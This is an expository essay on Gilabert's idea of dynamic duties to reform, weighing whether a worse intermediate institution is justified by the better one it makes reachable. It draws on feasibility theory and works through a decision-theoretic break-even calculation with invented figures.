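# Dynamic duties to reform: when a less good institution is justified by the better one it makes reachable

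## What a dynamic duty is, and the choice that tests it

A dynamic duty is a duty to change present circumstances so that a good outcome becomes achievable, or more achievable, later. The term comes from the political philosopher Pablo Gilabert, and it applies to a problem reformers often face when they cannot get the institutions they think best. Of the institutions they can get, the better one may lead to no further improvement, while a worse one makes it possible to reach something better than either. Supporters of the worse one then have to defend it by what it leads to. Some proposals for governing advanced AI depend on this kind of defence, because their supporters value a weak law or a narrow treaty largely as a step towards a stronger one.

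"Institution" here means any lasting arrangement of rules and roles, such as a voting law, a wage system, a court or a treaty body. An intermediate institution is one that people support at least partly because it makes a better one reachable.

Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, sets out the problem with four letters:

- P is the status quo.
- Q and S are the only schemes within immediate reach from P. Taken by itself, S is better than Q.
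- R is better than both. Nobody can reach it directly from P or from S, but people who are at Q can reach it.

Someone who compares only what is on offer today will pick S. Someone who also counts what comes afterwards may pick Q.

Gilabert's example is Celeste, the leader of a progressive party, who has to decide before an election whether to ally with a less progressive one. If she allied now (S), the alliance would win and carry out some policies of social justice, but the other party would dominate it and shape the agenda, and deeper reform would become very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If she instead stayed out, built up her party and waited for the next election (Q), an alliance would form on her party's terms. It would probably win, and its government would go much further with reform (R).

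Gilabert simplifies the example by stipulating that the party keeps growing, that the later alliance forms under its leadership, and that this alliance probably wins. A real party leader would have to guess at all of this, and during the wait, the people whom the first alliance would have helped would go without that help. Even with these stipulations, Gilabert concludes only that Q "may be all-things-considered preferable" and that Celeste has reason to look beyond what is immediately feasible, not that she must wait.

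Gilabert calls R the perfect outcome, but the argument requires only that R be better than S by enough to be worth the wait. The set-up also leaves open how Q compares with P. Q might be a real improvement, a step backwards, or, as with Celeste, close to the status quo but with a stronger party.

### What "within reach" means

Gilabert treats feasibility as a relation between an agent, an outcome and a set of circumstances. An agent has the power to bring about an outcome in given circumstances if and only if the outcome would occur if the agent tried, and the agent is able to try. The second condition is needed because people can fail to decide to act, or to carry out their decision, as well as fail to get the result they intended. Workers may know that management would give in to a long strike and still be unable to start one. Similarly, Celeste's plan to wait is feasible only to the extent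 that her party can sit out a winnable election without splitting.

Some obstacles are hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, which nobody can change. For example, no strike can win every worker in a country a wage above that country's average. Others are soft constraints, such as political culture or the workings of an economy, which make success less likely but can change over time. Unionising workers is easier in a country with a strong tradition of solidarity than in one where competitive individualism is rampant, but it is possible in both.

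Feasibility can be binary, meaning that an agent either can or cannot bring something about, or scalar, meaning that the agent can do so with some probability. A hard constraint makes an outcome impossible and so cancels the duty to pursue it, on the principle that "ought" implies "can", while a soft constraint makes the outcome less likely and only gives a reason to be weighed with others. Gilabert's strikers, for example, might ask for a 20% raise, with little chance of getting it, or for 10%, with a good chance. If they are in severe need, they should probably settle for the 10%, but if they are comfortable, they can more safely gamble on the 20%. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, goes further, arguing that the binary sense is almost useless in politics, where people mostly need to know how feasible one option is compared with another.

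Low odds alone do not remove a duty to try. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who threatens to kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in a single draw. You ought to draw, even though the chance of success is one in 52. This is a good argument against ruling out every option below some fixed probability, but it applies to Q only to a limited extent, because choosing Q means giving up S. You give up nothing by drawing the card, since the only alternative is not to draw.

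The scalar sense also changes how to read the case of P, Q, R and S. For convenience, Gilabert uses binary terms, calling R reachable from Q and unreachable from S, but he warns that claims of degree will often be needed. In actual politics, choosing S seldom rules out R completely. R is less likely from S than from Q, and the choice between Q and S depends heavily on how much less likely.

A scheme is accessible to the extent that agents can reach it from where they are, and stable to the extent that it is likely to remain in place once it exists. A scheme can be very stable but hard to reach, or the reverse. Gilabert's example is a society that distributes goods by need. Once established, it might be stable because a strong ethos of solidarity and financial penalties for those who do not contribute keep free-riding down. But people who are still trying to build that society have neither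 the ethos nor the penalties, so they need some other way of dealing with free-riders. R should be both accessible and stable, but Q can be too stable, because it has to last long enough to make R accessible and then be replaced by it.

### Dynamic duties and dynamic power

Dynamic duties aim to change present circumstances, rather than to achieve good outcomes within them as ordinary duties do. They usually aim to expand what an agent can do, although Gilabert allows for duties to reduce it and suggests eliminating nuclear arsenals as a possible example.

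A dynamic duty presupposes what Gilabert calls dynamic power. An agent has ordinary power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. An agent has dynamic power to the extent that the agent can now voluntarily determine whether circumstances change in ways that make the agent more or less able to determine the outcome. Lawford-Smith gives the example of someone who speaks no Portuguese but can enrol in a class today, and so has a way of coming to speak it.

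Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, argues that the feasibility of a reform can change over time. The paper is answering an objection it attributes to the philosopher David Wiens, that there is nothing new here because if a route to R exists, R was feasible all along by a long route, and it is confused to call it infeasible now and feasible later. Silva's counterexample is same-sex marriage in the United States, where support rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones. Silva argues that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s and high feasibility later, and was not already highly feasible in the 1980s by a complicated route.

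That shows feasibility changing, but it is a poor example of dynamic power, because no campaigner controls how one generation replaces another. Silva gives a better example: "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now and which take effect many years later. Opponents who would block an immediate change have less reason to fight a distant one, so a legislature that could not carry out a reform itself can make it feasible for its successors. Gilabert regards the disagreement raised by the objection as merely terminological. One can say that the language class gives a person a new ability, or that the person was always able to speak Portuguese by taking the class. This seems right, because what matters for a dynamic duty is that someone can choose to take the first step.

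It can be hard to say who that somebody is. Lawford-Smith counts individuals and organised groups as agents, but not uncoordinated crowds. A fruit-pickers' union can pick a whole vineyard before the grapes go bad, while the same number of unconnected people may be unable to. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, objects that many of the most important questions in politics are about people who have not yet organised, and whether they ever could. It also seems sensible to ask whether democracy is feasible in Equatorial Guinea. Southwood thinks one could answer that question without finding any agent able to install democracy there, since it might realistically come about only through gradual evolution.

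The difficulty is greater for a sequence of institutions than for a single reform. Someone must bear a duty, and the agent who would take the step from Q to R may not exist when people at P have to choose. Gilabert's definition concerns the growth of an agent's own power, but in long reforms the power often goes to someone else. Gilabert does mention political agents "and their successors", though those successors may want something different from what their predecessors wanted.

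### Principles, institutions and change

Gilabert divides a conception of justice into three levels: core principles, the institutions and social practices that put them into effect, and the processes of change that lead from present conditions to those institutions.

Gilabert illustrates these levels with the theory of the political philosopher John Rawls. At the first level, Rawls has two principles. One requires equal civil and political liberties, and the other requires fair equality of opportunity and an economy that does as well as possible by the worst off. At the second level, he argued that a property-owning democracy (in which many people own capital) or a liberal democratic socialism could satisfy these principles, but welfare-state capitalism could not. He said little about the third level, apart from stressing the need to fight the influence of money in politics, which makes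 it hard for poorer citizens to push for either alternative to welfare-state capitalism.

Dynamic duties arise at the third level because accessibility becomes the main concern there. One can rank R above S and S above Q by asking how well each would satisfy the principles if all were available. Gilabert calls such judgments evaluative. A judgment about what to do at P, given the obstacles, is prescriptive, and the ranking does not settle it. Failure at the third level does not discredit the other two. R can remain an aim even if nobody can reach it today, and there is even less reason to drop the principles that recommend it. But experience at the third level can give reason to revise those principles. Gilabert suggests that socialists could write civil and political liberty into their principles after seeing what happened in experiments that violated it.

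Gilabert gives two examples of what dynamic duties at this level might look like. In the first, workers without the vote mobilise to win it, then use it to press for social rights to minimum pay, limits on working hours, and safety at work. This is a plain case of dynamic power because the vote changes what the workers can obtain.

The second is Marx's account of the transition to socialism in two phases. Society first puts aside resources for maintaining the economy and for basic needs such as health care and education. In the first phase, people then receive consumer goods in proportion to what they contribute. In the second, they contribute according to their abilities and receive according to their needs. Distribution by need is better, because pay by contribution disadvantages workers with less natural talent. But it is out of reach at the start, because people still think in terms of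 exchanging equal values and there is not yet enough to go round. Paying by contribution would ease the move away from capitalism, since it rewards productive work rather than class position, which capitalism promised but failed to do. It would also encourage people to produce more, and greater abundance makes distribution by need more practicable.

The argument is stronger on scarcity than on culture. Incentives to produce may well bring abundance, but it is less clear why paying people by contribution for a generation would weaken the belief that people deserve the value of what they contribute, and it could easily strengthen that belief.

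Neither example has the full structure of Celeste's choice, because neither includes an S. The workers who demand the vote are not passing up anything better. Their case would be a test if they had a rival offer, for instance a large and immediate wage rise on condition that they drop the demand. They would then have to give up the wage rise to keep demanding the vote, and someone would have to explain why that was worthwhile.

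### How the sacrifice entered the argument

The idea of reform in stages is older than Gilabert's term. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls described nonideal theory, the part of a theory of justice that deals with unjust conditions, as the study of how a society might achieve or work towards a long-term goal, usually in gradual steps. The steps must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. For this reason, *Justice in Theory and Practice*, a discussion of utopianism and political action, calls Rawls's nonideal theory "transitional or dynamic".

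In *Global Justice and Poverty Relief in Nonideal Circumstances*, Gilabert (2008) recommends a "transitional standpoint", that of people who are partway through changing the institutions they act in. Suppose they can now reach a scheme that is very likely to create the conditions for a considerably better one. Gilabert concludes that if neither move involves an unacceptable moral sacrifice, there is a duty of justice to make both, and the second helps to justify the first. A 2009 article on socioeconomic human rights treats feasibility as a matter of degree. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) distinguish a categorical test of feasibility from a comparative one and apply both to principles, institutions and reforms. They note that reforms had received the least attention.

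The 2008 case has a first step and a second step, but no better alternative to the first. The 2017 case adds such an alternative, S, so taking the first step now means sacrificing something better. The verdict also weakens, from a duty of justice to an option that may be preferable. The weaker verdict is appropriate because, while it is fairly easy to show that people ought to take an available step towards something much better when they give up little by doing so, it is harder when they must turn down a good thing.

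### Supporting Q and obeying it

"Q is justified" can mean that people may support Q, must support it, or must obey it once it exists. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own argument.

To show that she may wait, Celeste has to answer the complaint that it is wrong to pass up policies that would help people now. She can do that by showing that waiting is defensible, even if another leader with the same evidence might defensibly join the alliance. To show that she must wait, she would have to show that joining would be wrong. That depends on the odds of achieving R, what she would have to give up to fulfil the duty, and whether others will do their part, as well as on how attractive R is.

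The duty to obey an institution is a separate matter. A citizen who campaigned for S and lost may still have to obey the laws of Q because a fair vote produced them, and that reason has nothing to do with R. Good reasons for setting up Q also do not by themselves give everyone a duty to comply with it. In the first of Marx's phases, for example, a worker with little natural talent takes home less than others for the same effort. The prospect of distribution by need in a later generation may be a good reason for the founders to start with pay by contribution, but it is much less obvious that it gives this worker a reason to accept the scheme's authority. Gilabert's account is about choosing a path and does not settle this point, although Gilabert holds that painful choices in a transition are less troublesome when the people who must live with the consequences make them.

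A case for Q over S, then, has to establish at least the following:

- R is enough better than S to make up for what people lose by passing S over.
- R is more likely from Q than from S. It is not enough to show that Q leads to R, since S may lead there too, only more slowly.
- Someone will be able to take the step from Q to R when the time comes, and willing to take it.
- The losses at Q, including any violations of rights, are ones that reformers may impose on the people who bear them.
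- The danger that Q becomes permanent, or leads to a catastrophe (T), is small enough to accept.

If all of this holds, people have good grounds for supporting Q. Showing that they are also obliged to support it requires explaining why the task falls on them.

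## When helping to reach better institutions becomes a duty

People have some reason to support any scheme that would help to bring about a better one, but they have a duty to support far fewer good causes than they have reason to support. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagined an institute in Montana that creates jobs for philosophers, shares out its benefits fairly, and writes to philosophers elsewhere asking them to pay dues. Simmons thought that nobody who got the letter would have to pay, and concluded that an institution cannot impose duties on people just by being fair. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, agrees that nobody has to pay, but his reason is that justice does not require people to help philosophers, though it would be nice to. He thinks we might have a duty to send the money if the institute were effective at giving homeless people what justice entitles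 them to and were the only organisation doing so.

Supporters of an intermediate institution face a similar test. Besides making the case for Q over S, they have to show that justice, or some other moral demand, requires R, and that no other route to R is as good, because a duty to reach R does not by itself require going through Q. They also have to show that the task falls to the people they are addressing and does not demand too much of them.

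### Rawls's natural duty of justice

Waldron defends Rawls's idea that everyone has a natural duty of justice, "natural" because people have it whether or not they have agreed to anything. The duty requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. It also requires them to help create just arrangements that do not exist yet, "at least when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves".

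A duty to support Q would most obviously come from the part about creating new arrangements, but that part covers Q only indirectly. It requires people to help create *just* arrangements. Q may not be one, but R is, and Q matters as a means to R. So this reason for supporting Q is only as strong as the evidence that Q leads to R.

The phrase "too much cost" is ambiguous. One could compare a sacrifice with what a person can bear or with the good it does, and it may look excessive on one measure but reasonable on the other. It is also unclear how to count sacrifices over time. A reform in stages may require a small sacrifice each year for thirty years, which can add up to more than anyone would have accepted at the start.

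A more serious gap is that Rawls mentions only costs "to ourselves". When reformers pass over S in favour of Q, much of the loss falls on others, such as the voters whom Celeste's first alliance would have helped. Whether reformers may impose such losses is a separate question. Rawls treated it as a question about which steps are morally permissible.

### Justice or beneficence?

Even when the burden is modest, the natural duty may require less of individuals than it seems to. Valentini (2021) argues in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* that the more injustice results from people failing to do their part, the less the duty demands.

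The argument starts from what it means to owe something as a matter of justice. Suppose that Carl, who is disabled, has paid Jenny's company to deliver food he depends on. He can demand the food, and the state may force her to deliver it. Suppose instead that Carl is a hungry man whom Jenny meets abroad, and that she is entitled to everything she owns. Jenny then has a duty of beneficence. She would act wrongly if she ignored him, but because she would be helping him with her own resources, he could not demand her help, he should be grateful for it, and there would be something wrong with forcing her to give it.

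Valentini thinks that duties of distributive justice fall first on states, because no individual can secure a whole society's rights to adequate resources. Individuals owe only a fair share of the work of building or reforming institutions that can. When some people do not do their share, it is not obvious that the others must make up for it. Valentini imagines a university whose rigid contracts mean that nobody covers for absent colleagues, so students miss classes. Seventy per cent of the staff campaign for better contracts and the rest do nothing. With some extra effort, the campaigners could succeed on their own. Valentini thinks that the students have a complaint against the university and the staff who do nothing, but not against the campaigners. The campaigners would owe the students this extra effort only if covering for colleagues were already part of their job. Similarly, citizens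 do not have to make up for others unless their country understands citizenship as including that duty.

If most people do nothing, the duty can disappear. John, a British shopkeeper, would have to put off refurbishing his shop to do his share for reform. Reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and John can be virtually certain that there will not be one. Valentini concludes that justice does not require him to waste his money, provided that he has very good grounds for thinking his efforts would be pointless. Otherwise, he should signal that he is willing to help, so that people do not all hold back because each expects the others to. People who helped to cause the injustice may have to campaign anyway, because that is the most credible way to express regret. And since John has saved the money he would have spent on reform, beneficence can require more of him, such as a larger donation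 to Oxfam.

The distinction between justice and beneficence seems sound, but it is less clear that John is permitted to do nothing for reform. Valentini takes other people's unwillingness as given, whereas Gilabert would treat it as a soft constraint, and it is one of the main things reformers try to change. John's money cannot win the reform this year, but it might pay for campaigning that makes his neighbours more willing in ten years. If it would not, he has no dynamic duty to give it either. So the disagreement is largely about how much one person's efforts affect what others will do later.

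If the duty is one of beneficence, it may oblige people to do something without obliging them to prefer Q to S. Beneficence leaves people some discretion over whom to help and how. Valentini thinks that it requires them to work for institutional reform when that is manifestly the most effective way of helping people in need. But it will seldom be manifest that Q helps those in need more than S does, because S helps them now and the benefits of Q depend on later steps.

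### Officials, citizens, states and firms

What someone can do for Q depends on who they are. Silva compares a US senator with campaigners who want a fairer health-care system. The senator can make a reform bill more likely to pass by voting for it, while the campaigners have to change the minds of voters and politicians, which takes far more time and money. The senator might lose the next election for supporting the bill, but the vote is still feasible. Officials can therefore seldom claim that they cannot help. Their office may also give them the kind of responsibilities that, on Valentini's account, let other people demand extra effort from them. Beneficence is a poorer ground for what they do in office, because it concerns what people do with their own resources, and the powers of an office do not belong to the official.

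A citizen's duty of justice is to do a fair share of the work of reform. Anything beyond that is usually beneficence, which fellow citizens can ask for but not demand.

A state that can secure justice at home owes its members that justice. Valentini argues that abroad it owes only a fair share of the work needed to build just global institutions. If Denmark failed to do its share, and the United States could complete the work by doing a little more than its own, justice would not require the United States to do so, although beneficence might.

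Valentini counts corporations among the collective agents that can have duties, but does not work out what a firm owes. A firm cannot secure distributive justice for a whole society, so its position seems closer to a citizen's than to a state's. But some firms helped to cause the injustice, which Valentini treats as an additional reason to campaign. Others are so large that Q would fail without their cooperation, so they cannot use John's excuse that their efforts would make no difference.

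### "Ought" implies "can"

Nobody at P can bring about R. If "ought" implies "can", then nobody at P has a duty to bring it about, and it may seem to follow that nobody has a duty to work towards it either.

Gilabert replies that the duty is to take the first step. Suppose someone cannot do X now but can do Y, and doing Y would make X possible. Because they cannot do X now, they have no duty to do it now, but they may have a duty to do Y. Similarly, people at P may have a duty to build Q, while the duty to build R arises only for people already at Q. The reason to build Q comes from how good R would be, which people can judge before they are able to build R.

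Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, define a dynamic duty more strictly, as a duty to change one's circumstances so that one acquires a new duty, and then to fulfil that new duty. For example, someone who earns too little to give Oxfam $1,000 a month might have a duty to find a better-paid job and then give the money. If they never get the job, they have violated the dynamic duty but not a duty to give $1,000 a month, because they never acquired that duty.

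Reformers who build Q and then make no attempt to replace it have failed in their dynamic duty under this definition, whereas under Gilabert's they have fulfilled that duty and then failed in an ordinary one. The stricter definition works well for one person changing jobs. It works less well for a reform that takes generations, because the people who build Q may die before anyone can replace it, and the most they can do is leave their successors able to continue.

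Gilabert's reply does not help if no first step leads to R. Southwood and Wiens discuss such a case. A repressive regime is going to stone a woman to death for adultery in 12 hours. It will not change its mind, and will kill her at once if anyone tries to free her. Everybody knows that she cannot be saved, but it still seems wrong to give up on saving her. This is puzzling if people can have duties only to do what they can. A dynamic duty does not solve the puzzle, because nobody can bring about circumstances in which saving her would be possible. Southwood and Wiens suggest that people may instead have a duty to *devote* themselves to saving her. People do this when, because saving her is important, they protest, lobby and do other things that would help if she could be saved. They thereby honour her status as a person, even though they do not make her rescue any more likely.

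That may be a good reason to protest, but not to choose Q over S. People who choose Q for the sake of R ask others to go without S. If R can't be reached from Q either, those others lose S and nobody gains R, and it is hard to see how devotion to an ideal could justify that. Southwood and Wiens themselves allow that other considerations can outweigh a duty of devotion. They say that if people could greatly reduce racial discrimination only by giving up on eradicating it, a duty to devote oneself to eradicating it need not be decisive.

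### Can anyone know that R is reachable?

The case for Q therefore depends on telling whether R is distant or unreachable, and some philosophers doubt that people can do this. Wiens objects that if a long route leads to R, then R was feasible all along. Silva rejects this objection, but even if Wiens is right, it would not help someone who wants to deny the duty. If R is already feasible, then people at P *can* bring it about, and the objection from "ought" implies "can" fails.

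The doubt about knowledge is more serious. David Miller and Wiens argue that someone who takes a first step towards justice today cannot tell whether later generations will take the remaining steps. Silva replies that this is too sweeping. Wiens does not say how long the "long term" is, and other scholars have used the phrase for periods from ten to 140 years. Silva thinks that people can sometimes make fairly accurate judgments about the next few decades, and again uses "sunrise" laws as an example. A law that banned meat advertising and required plain packaging for meat would have little chance of success today. But if the United States adopted it as a constitutional amendment that took effect in 50 years, it would probably survive, because amendments are so hard to repeal. This would work less well in the United Kingdom, where a simple majority in the House of Commons is enough to change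 the law. Silva concedes that nobody can judge whether a reform will be feasible in 500 years, and rejects the idea that we should then assume it will be.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can ever know, but the example is unusually favourable because a delayed amendment takes effect unless a later generation stops it. Most intermediate institutions lead to something better only if people at Q choose to take another step, which is harder to predict. Gilabert adds that ignorance is itself a soft constraint, so people may have a dynamic duty to study how institutions change. This duty is easier to accept than most, because people can usually do the research without giving up S.

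### When nobody can take the step alone

Another difficulty is that the first step may need several agents. Valentini imagines a couple trapped in a cave by a boulder. Tourists picnicking outside could easily move it together, but one person pushing alone would achieve nothing and might do harm. None is willing to help, and they all know this. By the time a rescue team frees the couple, lack of oxygen has damaged their brains. Valentini concludes that the tourists are bad people but none violated a duty to push, because each had a duty to push only if the others did too.

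This conclusion depends heavily on the stipulation that the tourists all know that nobody will help. If they are unsure, each of them can, acting alone, say "I'll push if you will." Saying this takes almost no effort, and once enough of them have said it, they all have a duty to push. Valentini accepts a duty to signal willingness in cases of doubt. This duty is also a small example of a dynamic duty, and Southwood and Wiens note that dynamic duties can include duties to encourage collective action.

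Now suppose five states could set up a court to settle disputes between them (Q), which might later develop into one that protects their citizens' rights (R). The court would be useful only with at least four members. A state that paid for it and found only one partner would have wasted its money, so no state has a duty to pay on its own. But each could ratify a treaty that takes effect only when four states have ratified it. Ratifying carries little risk, so a state can no longer excuse itself by saying that the others might not join. If it still refuses, it has to give another reason, such as that it prefers S or thinks the court unfair.

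Requiring four members also reduces the danger of building only part of an institution. Southwood and Wiens give the example of a surgeon who should not cut into a patient when the colleague who was meant to stitch the wound has gone golfing. Similarly, a court with power over only the two weakest of the five states might leave them worse off.

However, the treaty solves the problem only for the step to Q. The states will have to cooperate again to get from Q to R, and some may want only a court for disputes. A state that would accept the burdens of Q only to reach R can reasonably ask, before it ratifies, what the others will commit to.

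### Complying with Q

Once Q exists, people have to decide whether to obey it as well as whether to support it. Waldron argues that people have a natural duty to comply with an institution that is just, effective and legitimate. An institution is legitimate in his sense if there is good reason to treat it, rather than a rival, as the one that should do justice in the territory. Already being dominant there, or having more popular support than its rivals, may be enough. None of these conditions concerns what the institution will lead to.

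Waldron discusses only just institutions and leaves open what people owe to unjust ones. Rawls's version of the duty also covers institutions that are "as just as it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances". But Q may not meet even this standard if S was more just and within reach. Q's supporters could answer that S is no longer available. That may be true, but it is awkward for them to rely on this because they turned S down.

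Suppose the less talented worker in the first of Marx's phases thinks the lower pay unjust. Supporters of the scheme say that the worker should comply because the scheme will lead to distribution by need. This is a reason to comply, but only with rules whose violation would delay R, and one worker who quietly takes a little extra is unlikely to delay anything. It can even be a reason to disobey, since if a strike against pay by contribution would bring distribution by need sooner, R is a reason to strike.

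Waldron allows for something similar in a footnote. If a Bangladeshi interferes with another country's scheme of distribution to bring about a just global scheme, there may be no moral basis for condemning the interference, although interference that does not advance the global scheme would still be wrong. So the prospect of R gives the worker a reason not to wreck Q, but not a general duty to obey it.

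A general duty would need some other basis. One possibility is that a fair vote produced the rules. Another, which Waldron takes from Kant, is that people who disagree about justice are likely to fight unless they have a common institution to settle their disputes. As long as Q is not too unjust, the worker may have to obey it for reasons like these.

If progress towards R stops, the reason to comply that depends on R weakens and eventually disappears. It may be unclear when this happens, because a stalled reform can start again, and those who do well under Q have an interest in saying that R is still coming. It would help if the founders had said at the start what would count as progress, and by when. The other reasons to comply do not depend on R, so a worker who decides that the second phase will never come is not automatically free to ignore the rules. But supporters of Q can no longer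 justify the worker's lower pay as necessary for reaching distribution by need. They have to defend pay by contribution on its own merits or help to replace it.

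## Weighing the paths: value, probability and whether the next step will be taken

Gilabert suggests borrowing from decision theory to compare Q with S. Reformers would estimate how good each stage of a path is and how likely they are to reach it, combine these estimates into an expected value, and favour the path with the highest one. They would evaluate the status quo the same way. Gilabert gives no formula, and does not know whether any procedure could settle such choices mechanically. Writing the comparison out still helps, because some estimates matter far more than others.

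### The break-even probability

Suppose people at P care about the next N years. If they choose Q, they live under it for k years. After that they reach R with probability p (the continuation probability), fall into the catastrophe T with probability q, or stay at Q. Let uQ be the value of one year under Q, and uR, uS and uT the value of a year under R, S and T. The expected value of choosing Q is then:

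EV(Q) = k·uQ + (N − k)·[p·uR + q·uT + (1 − p − q)·uQ]

The first term is the value of the interim years. The bracket is the average value of a later year, weighted by the chance of each outcome. In the standard case S leads nowhere else, so EV(S) = N·uS.

Q has the higher expected value if p is above the point at which the two totals are equal:

break-even p = [N/(N − k) × (uS − uQ) + q × (uQ − uT)] ÷ (uR − uQ)

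The numerator is the sum of two yearly losses. The first is what people lose by having Q instead of S, scaled up because only the later years can make up for the interim ones. The second is the expected loss from catastrophe. The denominator is the yearly gain from replacing Q with R.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the horizon is 50 years and that Q either leads to R after 10 years or lasts the whole period. A year is worth 40 under Q, 60 under S and 100 under R, and there is no risk of catastrophe. S then gives a total of 3,000, while Q gives 4,400 if R follows and 2,000 if it does not. The break-even p is about 0.42, so on these figures Q can be the better choice even if it probably won't lead to R.

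A longer delay raises the break-even p, to 0.56 if the interim lasts 20 years instead of 10. Lengthening the horizon lowers it, but never below a third, because S goes on producing its benefits for the whole period too. The value of R matters much more. If a year under R is worth 200 instead of 100, a p of 0.16 is enough, and if R were astronomically good, almost any p would be. This sensitivity should make people wary, because uR is the figure they know least about and the one that supporters of Q have most reason to exaggerate.

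Adding a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which each year is worth −200 raises the break-even p from 0.42 to 0.62. On these figures, each extra percentage point of q, the probability of catastrophe, raises the break-even p by four points. Once q passes about 12%, no p is high enough, because p and q cannot add up to more than 1.

Gilabert gives the example of a transition that relies on a form of economic growth that could cause deep environmental destruction. He recommends first looking for a different way to give everyone access to the conditions of a flourishing life, and falling back on S only if there is none. This is good advice because the formula compares only the options someone has thought of. A redesigned Q that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1% would need a p of only 0.46.

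The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so a high score for Q does not show that reformers are permitted to impose the losses.

### When S can also lead to R

In practice S usually has some chance of leading to R. If that chance is r, and the move also takes k years, the value of S rises by (N − k)·r·(uR − uS) and the break-even p rises by r·(uR − uS)/(uR − uQ).

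If r is 0.05, the break-even p is 0.45 instead of 0.42, which hardly changes the decision. If r is 0.2, the break-even p is 0.55, so Q has to be nearly three times as likely as S to lead to R. A slow route from S to R also raises the break-even p, though by less than a fast one would. If S had an even chance of leading to R but took 30 years, the break-even p would be 0.58.

The formula undervalues Q by assuming that people who fail to reach R must stay at Q. If they could give up after ten years and switch to S, they would lose only the difference in value between Q and S over those ten years, and the break-even p would drop to about 0.13. So reformers who are considering Q should find out whether S will still be available later. If Celeste's party stayed out of the alliance and then failed to grow, the other party might offer her the same deal at the next election, but it could well offer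 a worse one.

| Change to the invented figures | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None (10 years at Q, no catastrophe, S a dead end) | 0.42 |
| 20 years at Q | 0.56 |
| 5% chance of catastrophe | 0.62 |
| 20% chance that S leads to R after 10 years | 0.55 |
| 5% chance of catastrophe and 20% chance that S leads to R | 0.75 |
| People who fail to reach R can switch to S after 10 years | 0.13 |

### Waiting at P

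Reformers can sometimes wait before choosing. Suppose a year at P is worth 30 and they put p at 0.4. On the original figures, Q has an expected value of 2,960, so they would narrowly prefer S, at 3,000. If they wait five years, learn nothing, and then choose S, they end up with 2,850, which is 150 less than if they had chosen S immediately.

But they might learn more about p by waiting. Suppose five years of study and small trials have a 40% chance of raising their estimate of p to 0.7 and a 60% chance of lowering it to 0.2. They would choose Q if the estimate rose and S if it fell, and the expected value of waiting would be 3,078, slightly more than that of choosing S at once. If a less informative study would only raise the estimate to 0.6 or lower it to 0.27, the expected value of waiting would be 2,994, and they should not wait.

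So waiting is worthwhile only if people expect to learn enough to change their minds, and only if Q and S will both still be available. Political offers tend to expire. Celeste's plan to sit out an election gives up S, so it is not waiting in this sense.

Staying at P may not be safe either. Gilabert points out that people may be unable to tell whether present conditions will last or what moral harms they will bring, so doing nothing can also mean choosing an uncertain path.

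### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Often nobody can estimate p with any confidence, but reformers can still decide if they know whether it is above the break-even point. If the break-even point is 0.42, disagreement among informed estimates doesn't matter when they all lie between 0.5 and 0.8, but it does when they range from 0.2 to 0.6.

For cases where people cannot assign probabilities, Gilabert mentions two decision rules. Under maximin, one picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximax, one picks the option with the best possible outcome. Gilabert thinks maximin may be appropriate if the stakes are extremely high and maximax if they are low. A society can gamble on R only if it is comfortable enough that a failed reform would not leave people destitute.

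On the invented figures, the worst outcome under Q is worth 2,000, if people stay there, or −7,600 if catastrophe is possible. S guarantees 3,000, so maximin favours S, while maximax favours Q because its best outcome is worth 4,400.

A drawback of maximin here is that it usually rules out the intermediate institution, Q, however likely Q is to succeed. S is better than Q by definition, so being stuck at Q will usually be the worst outcome. The exception is when S carries a danger of its own. Suppose S would relieve poverty quickly by expanding polluting industries, while Q would build a cleaner but poorer economy. The worst outcome might then be an environmental disaster under S, and maximin would favour Q. High stakes are therefore not always a reason to choose S.

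Maximax is just as insensitive to probability. If S had even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to R within ten years, its best outcome would be worth 4,600, more than the best outcome of Q, and anyone following maximax would have to switch to S. Using either rule seems unwise if one has even a rough idea of the odds. They are more useful for deciding how much risk to accept when the reasonable estimates of p fall on both sides of the break-even point.

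Gilabert rules out using uncertainty as an excuse to ignore the future. Reformers who choose S because "nobody knows what will happen later" are in effect assuming p is too low to matter, and they should have to defend that assumption as much as their opponents have to defend a high p.

### R can be feasible and still unlikely

The feasibility of R is different from p, though the two are easy to confuse. On Gilabert's account, feasibility depends on how likely agents are to succeed *if they try*. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, explains the reason for this condition with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Suppose that nothing would induce a certain lecturer to dance like a chicken in front of her students. She almost certainly won't do it, but it is perfectly feasible for her because she would succeed if she tried.

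The continuation probability, p, is the chance that people at Q will try to reach R, multiplied by the chance that they will succeed if they try. If the chance of trying is only 40% and the chance of success given an attempt is 90%, p is 0.36. On the original figures, reformers who used 0.9 instead of 0.36 would confidently but wrongly choose Q.

This mistake is especially tempting when the next step is easy but needs a great many people. Stemplowska imagines everyone in the world who can touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would probably all succeed, whereas a football team trying to carry out a plan to score a goal may well fail. Yet it would be absurd to think the worldwide nose-touching more feasible than the goal. Stemplowska concludes that the usual account of feasibility needs revising for collective action. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion,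 a calculation of p has to take into account the people who will not join in.

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, also objects to assuming that agents try, partly because people can be blamelessly unwilling to act. States may want to cooperate but hold back because the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate too. Wiens suggests that international economic cooperation broke down in this way between the world wars. Such fear lowers p just as much as selfishness does, but the remedy is assurance rather than incentives. Wiens adds that a society can use some of its institutional resources to make people more willing to act later, although it then cannot use those resources for anything else. Reformers at Q may therefore be able to raise p, but life under Q would be somewhat worse as a result.

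### Should reformers predict their own failure?

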